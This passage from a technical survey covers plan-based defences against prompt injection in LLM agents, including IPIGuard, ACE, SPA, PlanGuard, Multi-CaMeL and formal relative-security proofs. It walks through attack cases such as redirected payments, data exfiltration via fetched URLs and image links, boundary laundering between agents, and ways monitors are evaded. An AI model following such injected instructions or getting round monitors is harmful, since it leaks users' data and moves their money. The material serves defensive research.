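IPIGuard allows some additions to the plan. Its planner receives the request, the tool descriptions and trusted background about the user, and it writes a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a tool call, and an edge shows that one call needs the result of another. The planner fills in the arguments it knows and marks the rest as unknown. Software runs each call after the calls it depends on, and a model uses earlier results to fill in the unknown arguments. The model can also propose extra calls, but the software keeps only those to read-only tools. The agent can therefore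 open the link, but a hidden instruction on the linked page to send money has no effect.

An and colleagues recognise that an attacker may not need an extra call. If the user has asked the agent to pay for an order, a hidden instruction only has to change the account the money goes to. To counter this, they prompt the model to list any instruction it finds as a new call and leave the planned arguments alone. The software does not run the new call, but adds a made-up result to the model's input so that the instruction appears complete. The model can then return to filling in the arguments for the user's own payment. Unlike the restriction on new calls, this defence works only if the model follows the prompt.

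Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 27.19% of the time. The graph alone reduced this rate to 3.18%. Allowing extra read-only calls as well raised it to 4.77%, while using simulated calls instead lowered it to 0.32%. With both, it was 0.64%.

An and colleagues attribute the increase from read-only calls to harmless behaviour that AgentDojo counts as an attack, such as visiting a website the attacker named. But such visits are not always harmless. Willison pointed out in a 2023 post that an agent free to make any web request can send private data along with it. Opening a page can therefore leak a secret to the page's owner even if it changes nothing on the user's side.

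### Planning before seeing the installed tools

IPIGuard's planner reads tool descriptions, as CaMeL's does. Descriptions written by outside developers are another route for an attack. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on IsolateGPT with two ride-fare apps, QuickRide and MetroHail. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan, and a user who asked for fares saw only QuickRide's.

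ACE hides the installed apps from the planner. The planner reads the user's request and makes up the "abstract apps" needed to fulfil it, each with a name, a description, and input and output types. For a request to summarise a file, it might make up one app that loads documents and another that summarises text. It then writes a program that uses these apps, in a small subset of Python. Programs in this subset have one main function, if-statements and restricted loops, which makes them easier to analyse before they run.

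A second stage looks for installed apps that can replace the invented ones. It first compares descriptions numerically and discards poor matches. A model then decides whether each remaining app can do the job and writes code to convert between the two apps' formats. The system considers each pair separately, so QuickRide's description cannot affect whether MetroHail is a match.

ACE then checks each complete set of matches against fixed information-flow rules before any app runs. It would reject a plan that passed bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. Among acceptable sets, it prefers those that need fewer privileges, such as network or file access. If no set is acceptable, it stops with an error message. Otherwise the executor runs the plan with each app in its own container, and all messages go through a central process. The information-flow checks depend on the user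 labelling the data correctly, and ACE would miss a leak from an unlabelled source.

With ACE, no attacker's app ran in any of the 1,054 test cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. This follows from ACE's design, which never puts an app's output into the prompt of a model that plans or chooses apps. In the 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that ACE also stopped all the attacks in a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. But ACE doesn't guarantee that a matched app returns accurate information. QuickRide could still match the request for a fare and return a false one.

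### Plans for agents that keep data between requests

A plan lasts for one request, but many agents keep data for longer. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains hidden instructions and Tuesday's planner reads it, the attack is delayed by a day rather than prevented.

SPA, the system the paper presents, calls its planner once per request. The plan is a JSON list of steps, each of which is one of six kinds: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something to the user, branch, or loop. Steps can refer to values but cannot do arithmetic or run arbitrary code. Software can therefore determine from the plan alone which values feed into which steps, and check these flows against the label policy before anything runs. A deterministic interpreter then follows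 the plan exactly.

SPA abandons the request if the plan is malformed, breaks the policy or runs into a tool error. It never asks the planner for a corrected version, because the planner could then keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed the checks, and untrusted data could influence the adjustments.

After a successful run, SPA stores each result's value and label, along with a description that the planner wrote before seeing any tool output. For example, if Monday's run stored an invoice, the planner sees its description on Tuesday and writes a step to retrieve it. The interpreter then retrieves the value with its original label. Instructions in the invoice never reach the planner, but a false account number could still end up in a payment if the policy allowed it.

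To test this, *SPA* splits AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five turns. Without label checks, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, and the rate rose to 0.6% when later planners could read the stored values. The difference is small, but the attacks were not designed to have delayed effects. With label checks, the rate was 0.2%, including two successes from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan. The descriptions usually gave the planner enough information. Without label checks, later plans retrieved a needed result 95.4% of the time when it was in storage, and 80.1% of the time when the count includes cases in which an earlier turn had failed to store it.

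### A separate plan to check an ordinary agent

Adopting CaMeL, ACE or SPA means replacing the agent loop. PlanGuard keeps the loop and adds a monitor. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use an isolated planner that reads only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the calls it expects. Meanwhile an ordinary agent reads untrusted content and chooses its own calls. The monitor intercepts each one and applies three rules:

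- If the tool and arguments exactly match a call on the list, the call runs.
- If the tool is not on the list, the monitor blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's intent.

The third rule exists because two models rarely write the same arguments. One might put `last_week` where the other puts `lastweek`. With exact matching alone, the monitor wrongly blocked 27.00% of legitimate calls in one part of InjecAgent and 38.01% in the other. The judging model reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

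Gong and Deng made the underlying agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, easy to attack by telling it to execute any command in a tool's output. Without a defence, 56.90% of direct-harm attacks and 88.67% of data-stealing attacks succeeded, and with PlanGuard none did. But exact matching had already stopped all of them, so these results are little evidence of whether the judging model can detect malicious arguments. That model also reads the arguments and the agent's stated reasoning, and an attacker may have influenced both. Gong and Deng argue that format checks on dates, IDs and amounts would make it hard to hide an attack in the arguments.

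PlanGuard acknowledges a gap when the correct arguments are in untrusted content. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill in an email, the planner can predict a payment but not the correct account. PlanGuard's list of calls also doesn't set their order or limit how often each may run, so it constrains the agent less than a program does.

### Several agents

In some systems, one agent assigns subtasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built one with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

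The coordinator and the database agent followed their original programs, but one step in the coordinator's program put the summary in the text of its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated that text as its user's instruction and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also sent the data to the attacker. The notification agent followed this program, even though the attacker had influenced it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

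They argue that the problem arises in any group of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask for tasks that pass a tool's result to another agent. In any such group, at least one possible request makes an agent's plan depend on untrusted data. Using CaMeL in each agent still prevents attacks that would need to change the program of the agent that first reads the data.

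Multi-CaMeL fixes this by splitting each request between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads a `message` containing instructions. Tool results are passed separately as `variables`, which that planner cannot read. To send feedback to Dora, the coordinator would put the feedback in a variable and ask the Slack agent to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient. The interpreter enforces the split by refusing any message that depends on a tool's output. Labels stay attached to the variables, so policies can still apply in the receiving agent.

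For testing, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up, with these success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

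Every attack that got past per-agent CaMeL used boundary laundering. These attacks were rare, so most of the protection came from CaMeL itself. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark cannot show whether Multi-CaMeL helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Multi-CaMeL's completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than that of per-agent CaMeL, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

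CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which branch runs, so a value that depends on the data may keep a trusted label. Multi-CaMeL's implementation uses the same tracking and might let such a value into a message. Its design covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single parent. Agents that share memory or communicate directly with each other would need further rules.

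### The designs compared

| Design | Form of the plan | Enforcement point | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | One or more actions from a developer's list | Only listed actions have code to run | Attacks in the request, badly filled templates |
| Limited tools | A set of tools | Software disables all other tools | Order, number and arguments of permitted calls |
| Fixed list of calls | An ordered list with some blanks | Software takes each call from the list | The contents of the blanks |
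| Dual-model pattern | Steps that refer to sealed variables | The controller keeps untrusted text from the planner | False values inside the variables |
| CaMeL | A program in restricted Python | The interpreter runs the program and checks labels | Choice among written branches, data that the policies allow |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls | Software follows the graph and adds only read-only calls | Arguments filled in by a model that reads untrusted content, leaks through read-only calls |
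| ACE | A program that uses invented apps | Checks before the run, then an isolated executor | Dishonest apps that match, unlabelled data |
| SPA | A list of steps in JSON | Checks before the run, then a deterministic interpreter | Data that the policies allow, including stored data |
| PlanGuard | An unordered set of expected calls | A monitor checks each call the agent proposes | Repeated calls, arguments that only a model judges |
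| Multi-CaMeL | One program per agent | Each interpreter keeps tool outputs out of messages | Choice among written branches, dependencies the interpreter misses |

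## What has been proved about enforced plans

ACE, SPA and Multi-CaMeL stopped all or nearly all of the attacks in their tests, but those tests show only that particular attacks failed. Dongol notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) that Nasr and others got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to them, though most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A proof can cover every attack within a stated model, as the theorem by Abadi and colleagues does for control-flow integrity. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, makes such proofs possible for agents that fix their plan before they read untrusted content.

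### Noninterference and the calendar assistant

Noninterference is a standard definition of confidentiality, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that what an observer sees does not depend on secrets. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data and the observer is the attacker, who writes some of the content the agent reads and sees the messages that reach them. For a run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets the agent reads, Act(r) the content the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Noninterference then requires, for any two runs r₁ and r₂:

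if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂).

In other words, an attacker who sends the same email to two users with different data must see the same thing from both agents.

Many useful agents fail this test. Suppose an assistant answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. Its reply to the same request will differ depending on whether the user is free on Tuesday, so it violates noninterference by doing its job. The usual remedy is declassification, a policy that specifies what information the system may release. But someone has to write that policy for each task, and it doesn't identify what an injection adds to the disclosures the task already involves.

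Defining an agent as insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction is also too strict. If the attacker's email tells the assistant to send the user's availability, and it does, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### Relative security

Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model treats untrusted content only as data, never as instructions. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

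The idea comes from research on attacks such as Spectre, which exploit processors that run instructions early based on a guess. In that setting, a program is relatively secure if running instructions early leaks nothing that running them in order would not.

Call the real agent O and the reference agent V. A leak is a pair of runs that violates noninterference. O is relatively secure if, for all runs r₁ and r₂ of O with

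Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

there are runs v₁ and v₂ of V with

Act(v₁) = Act(v₂), Obs(v₁) ≠ Obs(v₂), Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁) and Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂),

where each vᵢ starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as rᵢ. All these runs must be complete. So if an attacker can use an injection to tell two values of the user's data apart, some input must also let the attacker tell them apart when the model ignores injections.

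The two reference runs must receive the same input, but that input can differ from the injected email. The calendar assistant passes because an injected demand for the calendar makes the real agent send it, and a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent send it too. If the assistant also has access to a private reset code, an injection might make it include the code in its reply. No email makes the reference agent do that, so the assistant fails.

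Because the reference agent may receive a different input, relative security can accept an agent that leaks more than its plan would. Suppose a plan reads a guess from the attacker and replies only with whether it matches a secret, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. For any two secrets, giving the reference agent one of them as the guess makes its replies differ. The real agent therefore satisfies relative security, even though an attacker without an injection would have to guess repeatedly. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input must be a function of the attacker's input alone. The agent in this example does not satisfy it.

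### Leaks, fences and locks

Dongol does not assume that the model can resist injections. The attacker chooses a parser, which determines what text the model treats as an instruction and what tool call it makes in response. The attacker also chooses an oracle, which determines when the model obeys. An injected call can use anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. The call happens between steps of the plan and leaves the agent's position in the plan unchanged, much as an attack step in the CFI theorem leaves the program counter unchanged.

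The simplest example is an agent that Dongol calls Leaky Summariser. Its plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email, and show the user a summary. The plan never opens a web page, but the agent has a tool, Fetch, that can. An instruction in the email makes the model call Fetch with the account number in the web address, which sends the number to the attacker. Two users with different account numbers would therefore produce different requests. The reference agent never fetches anything, so Leaky Summariser is not relatively secure.

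Fenced Summariser has the same plan and receives the same email, but the monitor revokes Fetch when the agent reads untrusted content, which is called a fence. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing.

A plan can also set the fence itself with a step called a lock, after which the monitor refuses further use of the Send tool. Dongol compares three places to put it:

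| Agent | Position of the lock | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After the agent has read the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle Fence | After the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early Fence | Before the email | Nothing |

Middle Fence fails because an injected call can run after the agent reads the email but before the lock takes effect. The agent's memory may still hold data from an earlier session, and the injected call can send that data even though the plan never would. In a processor, a barrier can go just before the code that would leak, but an injection can add its own call at any point after the model reads it, so the fence has to take effect by the first untrusted read.

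### Approving a tool or an exact call

A fence prevents the agent from sending anything after it reads an email. User approval is less restrictive, but what the user approves matters.

In Tool Approval, an agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that the user has approved, and sends it. Each approval permits one use of Send with any arguments. If the model follows an injected instruction after the user approves the reply but before the plan sends it, the injected call can send private data to the attacker. That call uses up the approval, so the user's reply is never sent.

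In Call Approval, the user approves the exact text, so the monitor allows an injected call only if it would send the same reply. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, which Dongol calls an event-level attacker, therefore learns nothing extra. But if the private data matches the approved reply, the injected call sends it one step early, and the monitor denies the planned call that follows. An attacker who can time the steps learns whether the data and the reply match, but only that. Call Approval is therefore secure at the event level but not at the step level.

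Event-level security also does not count a difference in the number of messages as a leak, because it compares two runs only if the same number of calls reaches the attacker between reads. Suppose an injection tries to open a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker could learn the secret from whether a request arrives, but an event-level comparison would miss this leak.

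### The fence theorem

Fenced Summariser is one agent facing one attack. The fence theorem generalises the result to every plan in PlanTERS's plan language. Let R be the set of tools that the monitor revokes whenever the agent reads untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure at the event level if:

- R contains every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No trusted input gives the agent back a tool in R.
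- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

The result holds for every plan, every oracle, and every parser whose instructions call only tools in R.

Throughout the run, the monitor refuses the tools in R whenever untrusted content is in the model's context. The proof relies on this fact, which holds because the same read that brings in the content also revokes the tools. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits. Both agents take all other steps together. Each run of the real agent therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, inputs and observations. This is stronger than the definition requires, and it means an injection cannot change the number of messages the attacker receives.

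The requirement that each injection cause a single call matters because a longer injected program could leak secrets. If it can overwrite the plan's variables, it can put a secret in one that the plan later sends. Dongol proves a separate theorem for injected programs that run in a sandbox, where the software discards their changes to memory. That theorem also requires the monitor to deny any reads the programs attempt.

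An agent that handles a series of emails needs its tools back after each one. If the monitor returns them while an earlier email is still in the model's context, the model can follow instructions injected in that email. A session fence returns the tools only after a new session has cleared the context. The theorem extends to this fence and to runs that never end if the oracle is fair, meaning that the model cannot obey injections forever and keep the plan from advancing.

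A fence also blocks the plan's own use of the tools it revokes. Dongol models an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which an issue in a public repository made the agent publish private data in a pull request. Revoking the pull-request tool at the first untrusted read stops the leak. But it would also block any pull request the agent might need to deal with the issues, as the user had asked.

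Relative security does not detect the agent's loss of tools under a monitor, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. Even a monitor that denies every call trivially satisfies relative security. Developers therefore have to check separately that the agent can still complete its tasks.

Dongol analyzed 25 small agents, including the examples above, and found that ten are secure and nine leak. For the other six, the verdict depends on a further condition, such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. Many of the secure verdicts cover only the attack written into the example. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every step of the proofs.

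### What a real deployment has to guarantee

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot confirm that a particular product fits them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own proofs, and lists the assumptions needed to apply them to a real system. Dongol's theorems need seven:

| Assumption | What it requires | What can go wrong otherwise |
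|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan | The model can skip a step or redirect a planned email |
| Complete mediation | All tool calls and untrusted reads pass through the monitor, which rules on them one after another | An unmonitored browser can send data out despite the fence |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The model can obey the content before the monitor revokes its tools |
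| Silent denials | The attacker cannot see any effect of a refused call | An error message or public log can reveal a secret |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply can load an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | The model can obey an old instruction once it has its tools back |
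| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan treats as trusted | Reading a calendar open to outside invitations would not trigger the fence |

Test software that checks and runs every tool call itself, as AgentDojo's does, provides complete mediation and mediated reads. The other assumptions depend on details that are easy to overlook. For example, suppose a user's private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. If an injection made the model try the tool, a visible refusal would reveal the setting even though the monitor worked correctly.

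An agent's long-term memory can carry untrusted content into a fresh session. In an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a document made the model save an instruction to its memory, which the software loaded into every later conversation. Later answers displayed an image whose web address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. Dongol shows that a session fence fails here if it treats the saved memory as part of a clean session. The fence theorem applies if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

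*PerMIT* (2026) deals with persistent memory directly. Its Lean proofs show that, in a single-user interpreter, runs that start from the same approved memory but face different attacks produce the same outgoing actions and replies if their transcripts meet a certain condition. Some results connecting these theorems to complete runs have only written proofs outside the checked interpreter.

The monitor's code must also implement the intended rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a monitor whose procedure for admitting tool calls provably matches its formal policy. On τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents must follow a company's policies, agents without the monitor made at least 33 forbidden calls, and those with it made none. When the monitor explained its refusals to the agents, their task success did not differ significantly from that of unguarded agents. However, the guarantee covers a policy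 for individual calls, and a call can satisfy such a policy without being part of any plan.

### Tools and planning errors outside the theorem

In PlanTERS, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it. Outside content has to arrive through a separate read that does not depend on the call. This excludes a search engine run by the attacker, who could see the user's data in a query and then choose the results. The restriction is substantial because web search is a common tool.

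The theorem also takes the plan as given. If the planner mistakenly writes a step that sends a private file to a stranger, the reference agent sends it too, and the comparison shows no difference. However, a developer can check the reference agent for excessive disclosure without considering injections. Dongol proves that if the reference agent reveals at most a certain amount of information and the real agent is relatively secure, the real agent also reveals at most that amount.

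Relative security also does not cover hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything. If an injected bill makes an agent pay the attacker a fixed sum, the attacker learns nothing new from the payment.

### Unwanted actions that leak nothing

A companion paper, Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), extends the comparison to such actions. An agent has relative integrity if any behaviour an attacker can cause is one the reference agent could also have produced from the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content.

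Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The plan makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. If text in the invoice says to change the payee to Mallory and the model follows the instruction, the agent still has relative integrity, because Mallory could have put her name in the payee field. If the text makes the agent pay both Mallory and Bob, the agent lacks relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Deleting Bob's email would also violate relative integrity, because the plan never deletes anything.

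For the formal version, let TE(r) be the list of trusted inputs and effects in run r, in order. An effect is a tool call that the monitor allowed. The condition applies to a run r if some other run has the same trusted inputs but a different list. There must then be a reference run v, with the same starting memory and trusted inputs, such that

TE(v) = TE(r).

The order matters because an attacker might delay a payment until after the user has cancelled it. If an agent pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice says, it still passes, because untrusted content does not affect its actions. Dongol treats this as a bug in the plan.

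An agent can have either property without the other. If an assistant sends the user's calendar to everyone who emails, an injection that makes it reply twice reveals nothing new but causes an extra action. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data in the web address of an image in its answer. The plan could already produce an answer with an image, so Dongol's model of the attack has relative integrity but still leaks data.

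Even both properties together may not be enough, because the leak and the action can match different reference runs. Suppose a support desk asks a quarantined model whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker can write one injected email that makes the model accept it for any customer, so the desk sends out that customer's order details. The reference agent already reveals whether a credential is correct, and it sends the same details to the real customer. But no single email makes it release the orders of two customers with different credentials. Relative robustness rules out the attack by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The desk can fix the problem by comparing the credentials in ordinary code.

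The fence theorem also holds for relative integrity and relative robustness under the same conditions. Dongol tested other defences on small examples. These defences include budgets, which limit the number of calls, and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it.

| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
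| Lock after the first untrusted read | No | No | No |
| Budget used up before the untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget still available after the read | No | No | No |
| Approval of a tool | No | No | No |
| Approval of an exact call | Yes, ignoring timing | Yes | Yes, ignoring timing |
| Allow-list of arguments | Yes | No | No |
| Spotlighting | No | No | No |
| Quarantined model without labels | No | Yes | No |

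Some of the positive verdicts apply only to the attacks in the examples. The allow-list, for instance, leaks under the attack described earlier that uses permitted and forbidden pages. Spotlighting fails because the proof assumes the worst possible model, which can ignore the marking, but spotlighting may still help with a real model.

A narrower defence can let an agent do more of its task than a fence would. If the agent pays bills, a fence on the payment tool would block the legitimate payment. A list of known billers would allow that payment and stop payments to anyone else, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

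### Plans that never mark untrusted data as trusted

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference without using a reference agent. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language with operations for prompting a model and for copying or clearing a conversation. The model can write code for the interpreter to run. As in CaMeL, values carry labels. LLMbda's labels record whether a value is untrusted, secret, both or neither, and a tool can refuse a value because of its label.

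Their theorem has to account for chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It also allows for runs that never finish or that stop at a failed label check. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν give the probability of each final result that the observer can distinguish. The probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs produce no result. The theorem guarantees that there is some ω such that

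μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, and the total of ω is at most 1.

For example, suppose a program outputs "done" with probability 0.9 for one secret and 1.0 for another, and otherwise never finishes. Setting ω to 1.0 for "done" satisfies the condition. Now suppose the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.6 and 0.3 for one secret, and 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. Then ω would need at least 0.6 for each answer, for a total of 1.2, so the theorem rules this program out. If all runs finish, μ and ν must be identical.

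Garby and colleagues proved their theorem for every program in the language, including those that run code written by a model, and checked the proof in Lean. The theorem also applies to the interpreter that calls the model in practice. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues show that it can leak secrets through dependencies it misses at branches. When a secret causes CaMeL to skip an assignment to a variable, the variable keeps its public label.

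LLMbda has an instruction, `endorse`, that marks untrusted data as trusted. If a plan never uses it, the guarantee does not depend on the model's behaviour, so even a plan from a completely compromised model can do only what the tools' label checks allow. The developer still has to label data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The theorem also assumes that all tools and data sources are part of the program, which is less realistic than modelling a live connection to a bank or inbox.

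Using `endorse` does not weaken the protection of secrets, but it lets an attacker's data through checks that require trusted input. Garby and colleagues gave an agent access to `endorse` and tested it with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the plan would never contain the tool call or file read that the attacker needed, so the early plan was generally enough to stop the attack.

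Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced those instructions. Without `endorse`, the agent could make neither the attacker's payment nor the one the user wanted. In tests without attacks, removing `endorse` reduced successful runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

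## Misuse of permitted steps: return-oriented programming and its counterpart in agents

Most plans still let the agent use some tools after it reads untrusted content, and an attacker may be able to do harm with those tools alone. Attackers of ordinary programs faced a similar restriction once operating systems stopped them from running their own code.

### Return-oriented programming

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that attackers who reuse a program's existing code don't need to call whole library functions. In return-oriented programming, the attacker chains short runs of existing instructions, called gadgets. Each gadget does one small thing, such as loading a value, and ends with a return instruction, so an attacker who controls the return addresses on the stack can make each gadget lead to the next. The attacker adds no code but makes existing instructions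 run in an order that no programmer intended.

Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues found that the C libraries of two very different processor families, x86 and SPARC, each contain enough gadgets to perform any computation. Their paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, is longer than Shacham's and supersedes it. Many x86 gadgets are accidental, because x86 instructions vary in length and a processor that starts reading in the middle of one will find a different instruction. According to a figure cited by de Clercq and Verbauwhede, 80% of the gadgets in the C library arise this way. SPARC instructions all have the same length, which rules out such misreadings, but return-oriented programming works there too.

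Roemer and colleagues concluded that an attacker can make a program carry out malicious computation without adding malicious code to it, and they recommended wider use of control-flow integrity (CFI). Some narrower defences checked only for misuse of return instructions, so a variant of the attack that used no returns defeated them.

### Why coarse policies were not enough

A shadow stack stops a chain of gadgets at the first false return. Processor makers have also added hardware protection in response to return-oriented programming. *PAC it up* (Liljestrand, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a feature of ARM processors that attaches a short cryptographic code to an address so that a program can detect a forged address.

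To save time, many early CFI schemes left out the shadow stack and let a function return to the point after any call in the program. Conti, Crane and colleagues explain in *Losing Control* that attackers can still perform any computation under such coarse policies, because the policies allow transfers that the original program never makes. Other schemes added run-time checks for suspicious behaviour, but Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) found in *Stitching the Gadgets* that these checks were ineffective too.

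In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) tested a coarse policy on a very small program with a typical memory error. The policy was stricter than the published schemes they based it on. It removed 99% of possible targets on average and reduced the gadgets within the attacker's reach from 128,929 to 1,462, but five of the remaining gadgets were enough to run arbitrary code.

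They suggest trying every new CFI scheme on a small program like this one. A scheme that fails the test will probably also fail on larger programs, which contain more code for an attacker to use. Passing the test does not show that the scheme is secure.

### Control-flow bending

Carlini and colleagues also examined how much protection a perfect control-flow graph would give. They defined an ideal policy, fully-precise static CFI, which allows a transfer only if some legitimate run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to implement this policy, but any stricter fixed graph would break the program.

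Even this policy applies to each transfer separately, regardless of the transfers before it. An attacker can therefore combine transfers from different legitimate runs into a path that matches none of them. Carlini and colleagues call this control-flow bending.

They studied six programs by hand, assuming an attacker who can write anything to the program's memory at one moment. The table shows the most such an attacker could achieve under the ideal policy. "Confined code" means that the attacker can run code inside the program but make only some requests to the operating system.

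| Program | Without a shadow stack | With a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | Arbitrary code | Reading files and memory |
| Apache, a web server | Arbitrary code | Arbitrary code |
| smbclient, a file-sharing client | Arbitrary code | Arbitrary code |
| Wireshark, a network analyser | Arbitrary code | Arbitrary code |
| Xpdf, a document viewer | Arbitrary code | Confined code |
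| The MySQL database client | Arbitrary code | Confined code |

The shadow stack helps nginx because it leaves the process that handles web requests with no permitted path to the code that launches other programs. It makes little difference to smbclient, which carries out commands on a file server, because an attacker who controls its memory can make it carry out any command the user could. Carlini and colleagues write that CFI here "adds no more value than a system call filter", which is a list of permitted requests to the operating system.

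These results depend on the attacker first controlling memory. The known bugs in nginx, smbclient and Wireshark allowed this, but the bug in Apache no longer did once CFI was in place. Carlini and colleagues could not reproduce the public exploits for Xpdf and MySQL. Their main finding, that powerful attacks remain possible in five of the six cases, is therefore based on real bugs in three cases and on assumed control of memory in the other two. They still consider CFI with a shadow stack worthwhile because it forces attackers to design a separate attack for each program.

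A monitor for an agent can have the same weakness if it checks only which call may follow which. Suppose an agent has two legitimate routines:

- Read a public page, summarise it, post the summary on a website.
- Read a private file, summarise it, save the summary in a folder.

A graph of permitted steps would allow summarising after either kind of read, and either posting or saving after summarising. It would therefore let the agent read a private file, summarise it and post the summary on the website. This sequence is not a legitimate routine, even though each of its steps belongs to one. To block it, the monitor has to record which kind of read came first, much as a shadow stack records which call came first.

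### How many sequences a tool list permits

A list of allowed tools is an even coarser policy, because it permits any tool to follow any other. If an agent has k tools and may make up to n calls, the number of possible sequences is

k + k² + … + kⁿ.

If an agent can choose any of five tools for each call and make up to four calls, there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 possible sequences, whereas a fixed list of calls permits one. With ten tools and up to ten calls, there are more than 11 billion.

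Simple rules can remove many of these sequences. Suppose one of the five tools reads a private file and another sends email. The following table counts the sequences that remain under different rules:

| Rule | Permitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Any tool in any order | 780 |
| No email after reading the private file | 653 |
| Each tool at most once | 205 |
| Both restrictions | 159 |
| A fixed list of calls | 1 |

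A lower count does not always mean a safer policy, for the same reason that the average reduction in targets is a poor measure of CFI. The second rule removes only 127 sequences, but in those the agent could email what it found in the file. The third rule removes 575 but still lets the agent read the file and then send one email. The counts also don't include arguments, so a single permitted email might go to any address.

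*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task. Removing one tool from the example lowers the count from 780 to 340. But the survey also notes that many failures appear only after several tool calls, and a shorter list doesn't control how the agent combines the remaining tools.

### Calls that do harm together

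Checking each call's arguments helps, but a series of acceptable calls can still have a result the user would not accept. *Trident* (2026), which presents a design for agents that revise their plans, gives the example of several payments that each stay within a cap but together exceed it. If the cap is $5,000, an injected instruction could make the agent pay $4,000 three times. A monitor that checks each payment separately would approve all three, even though they total $12,000.

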